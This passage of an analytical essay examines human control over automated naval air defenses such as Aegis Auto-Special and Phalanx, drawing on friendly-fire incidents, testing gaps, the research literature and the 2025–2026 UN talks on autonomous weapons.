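- **Earlier runs:** On the screen, drones had appeared to keep coming after they had turned away. A tracking computer that loses an object for a moment may "coast" its track, extending it along the last known course. The crew had therefore learned that an approaching symbol could be harmless.
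- **Fear of debris:** The investigators found a widespread belief in the fleet that shooting one of these drones within two nautical miles (3.7 km) would damage the ship. By the ranges used here, Phalanx opens fire just inside that distance, so a crew that held this belief would have had no safe moment to use the gun.

Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, blamed both the controllers and the ship. He wrote that "false confidence in the system" had slowed everyone's reaction, and he took administrative action against the captain and three watch officers. The investigating officer found that the captain had both the means and the duty to defend the ship, though one reader of Navy Matters objects that a ship on a range should not fire without clearance. The officer is right that the captain had the authority, but a captain who first considers using it when the alert sounds has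 very little of those 8 seconds left.

Automatic mode might well have stopped the drone. But it could also have fired at drones on normal runs before they turned, and in an exercise it can endanger other ships or aircraft, as the Yugiri accident suggests. It would have been better to turn each drone well outside gun range and let the Phalanx operator fire, without asking permission, at any drone that came closer than an agreed distance.

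### What scripted tests leave out

Filipoff argues that scripted training can hide a decline in technical skill. His best evidence concerns the weather and sea conditions that affect radar. In 20 live-fire exercises, the distance at which the SPY-1 radar began to track a target firmly varied by up to a factor of three or four. At a third of the 25 km used in the earlier examples, a missile flying at 300 m/s would be 28 seconds away when firm tracking began, and one flying at 900 m/s would be only 9 seconds away.

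The Navy center that develops surface warfare tactics largely conceded this point after missile attacks on US ships in the Red Sea in October 2016. In a statement that Filipoff quotes, it acknowledged that its best understanding of such effects had come from simulations and from exercises in easier conditions off Virginia and Southern California. The center updated its guidance for Aegis, SSDS and the SPY radar, restored an advanced course for radar operators, and sent teams to every ship that had deployed or was about to. Filipoff gives the Navy credit for these changes but asks whether it knows any more about the Baltic or the South China Sea than it knew about the Red Sea before the attacks.

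Scripting a test protects people and lets testers repeat the same attack against two versions of the software. But tests on a range cleared of other traffic can show only how well a defense stops attackers, not how often it would fire at an airliner or a returning jet. Crews can check their doctrine against real traffic with the fire inhibit switch at red, though that tests the rules and not the people who have to decide under attack.

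Faulty identification equipment is harder to include, because a crew that knows about the fault will allow for it. On USS Gettysburg, the watch believed IFF was working. A realistic simulation would switch off IFF without warning and measure how long the crew took to notice. It would also include other ships and their aircraft, since the U.S. Navy found that too little training with the rest of the strike group had contributed to the Gettysburg accident.

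The tests and simulations also leave out tired crews. Investigators of other accidents on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which Gettysburg was defending on that deployment, found that the captain and navigator had been extremely short of sleep about halfway through the eight months at sea. They also described "a numbness among the crew" in some parts of the ship, according to *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor in Series of Costly Navy Mishaps* (2025). Those findings don't cover the sailors at Gettysburg's missile consoles. The Navy could measure the effect of fatigue on air defense crews by running the same simulated raid on a ship's consoles in the first week of a deployment and again in the fifth month, near the end of a night watch.

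## Is approving a rule in advance enough human control?

Suppose the captain of an Aegis ship expects a cruise missile attack. At noon the captain activates an Auto-Special rule for low, fast objects heading for the ship, and the tactical action officer turns the fire inhibit key to green. At 3 p.m., while the captain is asleep, a track meets the rule's conditions and the ship fires.

In automatic mode, a weapon may fire at an object because the captain decided three hours earlier to shoot at any object like it. No one decides whether to shoot at that particular object. People who study these weapons disagree about whether this gives a person enough control over the shot, especially if the object turns out to be a friendly jet.

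### The captain's intent

Captain Galluch thinks a person can control the shot by approving the rule in advance. He told Scharre that the goal is always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon", even in Auto-Special. Scharre agrees, and describes doctrine as a way for captains to make some decisions beforehand. On this view, the conscious decision came at noon and the computer carried it out at 3 p.m.

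Lewis (2018) argues in *AI and Autonomy in War* that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook the larger process by which militaries use force. Here, that process includes the intelligence about the missiles, the board that drafted the rule, the captain's approval and the sailors on watch.

If the captain had instead given the rule to the tactical action officer at noon, as an order to shoot at anything low, fast and inbound, most people would say the captain was in control when the officer fired at 3 p.m. But the officer might hear a pilot on the radio and hold fire, even though the order didn't cover radio calls. An automatic system can't make an exception that nobody wrote into its rules, so a person still has to supervise it.

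Scharre does not extend this argument to the 2003 Patriot. Its operators relied on the designers' rules and may not have understood what the designers intended. If a commander had switched the battery to automatic at noon and it had fired at 3 p.m., the choice of target would have reflected the designers' judgment more than the commander's. The supervisor could also be very inexperienced. Scharre reports that a 22-year-old second lieutenant, fresh out of training, made the call in the first shootdown, which killed the two British airmen.

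Hawley, who led the Army's study of those accidents, told Scharre that Aegis crews also have better opportunities to learn. Their ships operate around the world, so they get regular feedback on how well they use the system, while deployed Patriot crews mostly watch their screens. He also said Navy leaders were "absolutely paranoid" about another accident like the one on USS Vincennes. Scharre saw the nearly 30 years without such an accident as evidence that a careful organization can run a very complex weapon safely. The Gettysburg shootdown in 2024 weakens that evidence, but it is not a clear case against advance approval, because the captain ordered those shots during the incident.

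The argument from intent is weaker when the rule does not do what the captain meant. In the earlier example, the captain approved the wording of a rule meant to stop missiles but did not foresee that it would also match a friendly jet. Captains can reduce this risk by testing their rules.

The argument also applies less well to Phalanx. The gun's own program determines what counts as a threat, so a captain who puts it in automatic is in much the same position as the Patriot commander.

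### Too little time to use a veto

Bode and Watts are more concerned with what operators can do during an engagement. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defense systems and examined several accidents in detail. They concluded that human control had become "meaningless" because the systems are often too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and because each newly automated task has left operators with less to decide.

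They also argue that this minimal role has become a norm, a shared idea of what is appropriate. Militaries operated air defenses this way for decades, and the practice came to seem normal without any government having to announce that a few seconds of supervision were enough. Diplomats now trying to define adequate control may therefore accept a low standard that the public never debated.

In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for Britain's defense ministry, told Parliament that a person must authorize weapons release even for systems such as Phalanx. In automatic mode, that authorization can only be the decision to switch the mode on.

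The table applies their five levels of control to the ship at 3 p.m.

| Level | What happens at 3 p.m. |
|---|---|
| 1. A person deliberates about a specific target | The officer studies the track and decides whether to attack it |
| 2. A person picks from a suggested list | The computer lists several tracks, and the officer picks this one |
| 3. A person approves the program's choice | The computer picks the track and waits for the officer's approval |
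| 4. A person has a limited time to veto | The computer picks the track and fires unless the officer stops it |
| 5. No human involvement | The computer picks the track and fires, and nobody has a chance to stop it |

The noon rule belongs at level 4 if the officer is watching and has time to react, and otherwise at level 5. The captain's decision at noon does not change the level, because the scale measures only what people do when the system picks a target. Bode and Watts consider that moment decisive. They accept that limits on a weapon's design and use matter, but argue that these cannot make up for a person who has no real say over a specific target.

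Approval at 3 p.m. would not necessarily be better. Suppose the captain had chosen Auto SM, which is at level 3. Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed, level 3 becomes level 4 in practice. With a missile arriving in 28 seconds, the officer would see mostly what the rule had already tested: speed, altitude, heading and identity. The officer's approval would add little unless the officer knew something the computer did not.

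This supports the worry about approval under time pressure, but it also makes advance approval look better by comparison. The captain approving the rule at noon has time to study the intelligence and the flight schedule but cannot see the target, while the officer at 3 p.m. can see the track but has only seconds to think. Against a slow drone, the officer would have minutes, and the officer's approval would be worth much more.

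Their evidence is more useful for showing how control fails than for estimating how often it fails. They chose their detailed cases because a defense had shot down the wrong aircraft, so they left out the many times that operators correctly held fire. In one case, on Vincennes, crew members misreported good data and then carried out each step of the launch themselves. This supports the claim that operators have a very difficult job, but it does not show that the computer had taken over their decision.

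### Why campaigners did not object to Phalanx and Iron Dome

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty (2020) explains that the coalition's proposed treaty would apply to any weapon that uses sensors to select and engage targets, including Phalanx and Iron Dome. She thinks the treaty would be unlikely to restrict these two systems because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled environments, they target munitions rather than people, and a person can override them.

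Bode and Watts object that the override is useful only if operators know what is happening around them and understand how the computer chooses targets. In the accidents they studied, operators did not always know both. They also warn that people who debate only future weapons will overlook the standards already set through the use of existing ones.

Experience with Phalanx casts some doubt on all three of Docherty's reasons:

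- **Controlled environment:** Yugiri's gun shot down the jet towing its target during a planned exercise.
- **Munitions, not people:** The current version of Phalanx can also engage helicopters and small boats.
- **Override:** The gun can fire its first burst before an operator reacts.

Iron Dome fits her description better, since its usual targets are unmanned and an officer normally approves each launch.

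Docherty also wrote that people need to understand the weapon and its surroundings and have time to deliberate, and that it is not enough for an operator "merely to flip a switch". She recommended limits on when and where a weapon can operate, partly so that the information people had when they switched it on does not go out of date. The noon rule might meet these standards on a quiet stretch of ocean, where little changes in three hours, but fail them in a busy strait.

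It is unclear whether the Stop Killer Robots campaign still thinks Phalanx needs no new restrictions. Its undated *Frequently asked questions* page says there are no verified reports yet of weapons that use sensors to choose a target, and decide where and when to attack, without human approval. But USS Jarrett's Phalanx chose its own target in 1991, so the statement can be true only if switching the gun on counts as approval, or if the campaign does not have such defenses in mind.

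Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) describes users' understanding of how a weapon functions as a key part of meaningful human control. Bode and Watts recommend something similar. A sailor who can switch Phalanx on but does not know what it will treat as a threat would not meet that standard.

### What governments and the Red Cross say

Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In May 2025 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of its expert group, asked whether people could exercise control before a system selects and engages a target by itself. That question describes the noon rule almost exactly.

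Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, recorded states' answers. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly beforehand, and Australia said the law did not always require control during the engagement. France said that people should limit the mission in time, space and purpose, that the operator should be able to monitor the system's reliability, and that some situations would need more direct control. Russia also accepted indirect methods, such as limits on targets and duration, but wanted each state to choose its own methods.

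The United States said human control was one way of complying with the law of war, not a separate legal requirement. Austria wanted control during the engagement as well as development. The International Committee of the Red Cross said people must keep control over the weapon's effects, but did not ask for direct physical control at all times. Under most of these positions, the noon rule could be acceptable if the captain had set suitable limits.

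Human Rights Watch disagreed. It said people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because they have to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive in the circumstances then. This objection is strong in a city, where a street can fill with people after a commander approves the rule, but weaker over empty ocean, where a captain can judge in advance that shooting down a cruise missile will probably harm no civilians. Ireland similarly suggested that the open sea might require less direct control than a populated area. Human Rights Watch replied that a weapon built for one setting may be used in others or misused.

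GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of December 18, 2025, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A weapon can meet this description even if an operator set the parameters of its targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair added this point because some participants feared that the word "identify" would narrow the definition. Without the addition, a navy could argue that its weapon was not autonomous because the captain had identified the target by setting those parameters in advance.

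Auto-Special therefore appears to fall within the draft, though the text allows states to exclude some types of weapons later. It also lists ways to maintain human control:

- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it deactivates or destroys itself
- a bar on significant changes to the mission's settings by the system itself

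A captain could meet most of these with a well-written rule and an attentive watch. But in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objects that the draft does not clearly ban weapons that lack such control. It also wants to restore a passage calling for effects that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible. That passage would have suited the noon case, because a captain who cannot predict what a rule will do has little control over it.

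At the group's final session of 2026, Turkey said the text should not require constant direct human control at every phase, according to a United Nations transcript.

On November 21, 2026, the member states gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the result. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest.

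Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Nearly 100 states pushed for binding rules in November, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any member can block a decision (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). The campaign called the agreement a weakened result (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

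Deptula opposes any new treaty limits. He argues that designers can build human oversight into these weapons and that existing law already covers them. He also claims that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate because, by definition, they select their targets. That does not follow, since the system in the worked example selected its targets under the rule and still fired at a friendly jet. His point that computers do not suffer from stress or lack of sleep is more persuasive. The captain approving the rule at noon may also judge better than an exhausted officer deciding at 3 p.m.

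### What the captain has to know

Bode and Watts argue that for meaningful control, the operator must meet three conditions for each specific target. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, must understand the situation, and must be able to question the computer's choices instead of trusting it too much. A captain can partly meet these conditions when approving a rule in advance, but needs answers to four questions.

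**What will the rule match?** The captain needs to know which real objects would meet the conditions, including harmless ones. The captain can learn some of this from tests of the rule with the key at red. If someone activates another rule at 1 p.m., the two rules may interact, so the captain's approval no longer covers what the ship is running.

A captain who approves a rule in advance has to estimate what traffic will pass while it is in force. If two friendly aircraft pass the ship each hour, the rule will apply to six between noon and 3 p.m. If 20 jets also return from an unexpected mission, it will apply to 26, more than four times as many as the captain expected.

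**Do the sensors and IFF work?** On Gettysburg, the watch wrongly believed that IFF was working. A captain with the same false belief would approve the noon rule on a mistaken basis, and the mistake would be the same whether the ship fired one minute later or at 3 p.m.

**When does the approval end?** Even a captain who gets everything right at noon may be wrong by 3 p.m., because flight plans change and equipment breaks. Suppose that such changes happen at a steady average rate, and that the crew suspends or corrects the rule whenever it notices one. Then:

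chance that no unnoticed change has occurred = e^(−hours since approval × share of changes the crew misses ÷ average hours between changes)

Here e is about 2.718. The table assumes one important change every 12 hours, on average.

| Time since approval | Nobody checks | The crew misses 20% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 98% |
| 3 hours | 78% | 95% |
| 12 hours | 37% | 82% |
| 24 hours | 14% | 67% |

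These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that an attentive crew can keep an approval sound for much longer. The approval is sounder after 12 hours with the crew watching than after three hours with nobody checking.

A time limit helps only if someone checks the facts again before renewing the approval. It can also be dangerous, because if the approval ends at 2:59 p.m. and a missile appears a minute later, the ship has lost its automatic defense when it needs it. An alarm ten minutes before the deadline would give the crew time to decide whether to renew the approval.

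It may be safer to tie the end of the approval to events. The captain could order the watch to suspend the rule if IFF fails, friendly jets take off or the air defense commander changes the weapons control order, because these changes make the noon decision unreliable. But the watch can't respond to a change that nobody notices, so the captain also needs a time limit.

Limiting the number of engagements limits the harm from a mistake. If IFF failed as ten friendly jets returned, a system limited to two engagements would fire at no more than two of them. In a raid of eight missiles, the same limit would leave six for the crew to handle unless someone renewed the approval within seconds. The limit is therefore reasonable only if someone is ready at the console.

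### A ship with nobody aboard

In an interview with the Army magazine *Army AL&T* while he was writing *Army of None*, Scharre rejected the argument that Aegis is a precedent for fully autonomous weapons. Using Aegis as a fully autonomous weapon, he said, would mean putting it in Auto-Special, turning the ship toward enemy territory and having everyone get off. He did not think this would necessarily be illegal, but he considered the risk vastly different.

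The captain of the empty ship could have the same intent, write and test the same rule, and activate it at noon, and the ship could fire at 3 p.m. under the same conditions. If intent alone were enough, it would not matter that the crew had left. Scharre's defense of Aegis therefore depends on supervision as well as on the captain's intent.

Without a crew, nobody notices when the captain's information has gone out of date, so the "Nobody checks" column applies. Mistakes are also more likely to repeat. Suppose IFF has failed and friendly jets are returning five minutes apart. A crew that takes four minutes to recognize its first mistake can still save the second jet. A ship without a crew could keep firing at the jets until it ran out of missiles or the rule expired.

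The experts' draft might not prevent this. It allows a weapon to deactivate itself instead of requiring someone who can switch it off. A timer that ended the rule at 4 p.m. could satisfy that measure, but it would not save a jet that arrived at 3:05. The draft's limits on targets, area and number of engagements would offer more protection if someone had chosen them well.

An operator ashore could restore some control through a data link. In the worked example, the defending missile took about 14 seconds to reach the friendly jet, so a five-second delay in the link would use up more than a third of the time available to recognize the mistake and abort. The operator might also lack information that a crew would have, such as a lookout's report.

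If the link failed, the ship would have to either stop firing automatically or continue without supervision. Stopping is easier to justify when nobody is aboard, because protecting the crew is the strongest reason for accepting the risk of automatic fire. The same rule may be worth that risk on a destroyer with 300 sailors but not on an empty ship in the same place, unless the empty ship is protecting people nearby.

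Scharre's example also changes the ship's purpose from defending itself to searching enemy territory for targets. In a war, most objects that match a rule for things flying toward the ship will be attackers. A ship searching for targets would encounter a much wider range of objects, including civilian vehicles and aircraft that pose no threat to it. The captain would have to predict at noon what all of them might look like at 3 p.m., with nobody there to correct the prediction.
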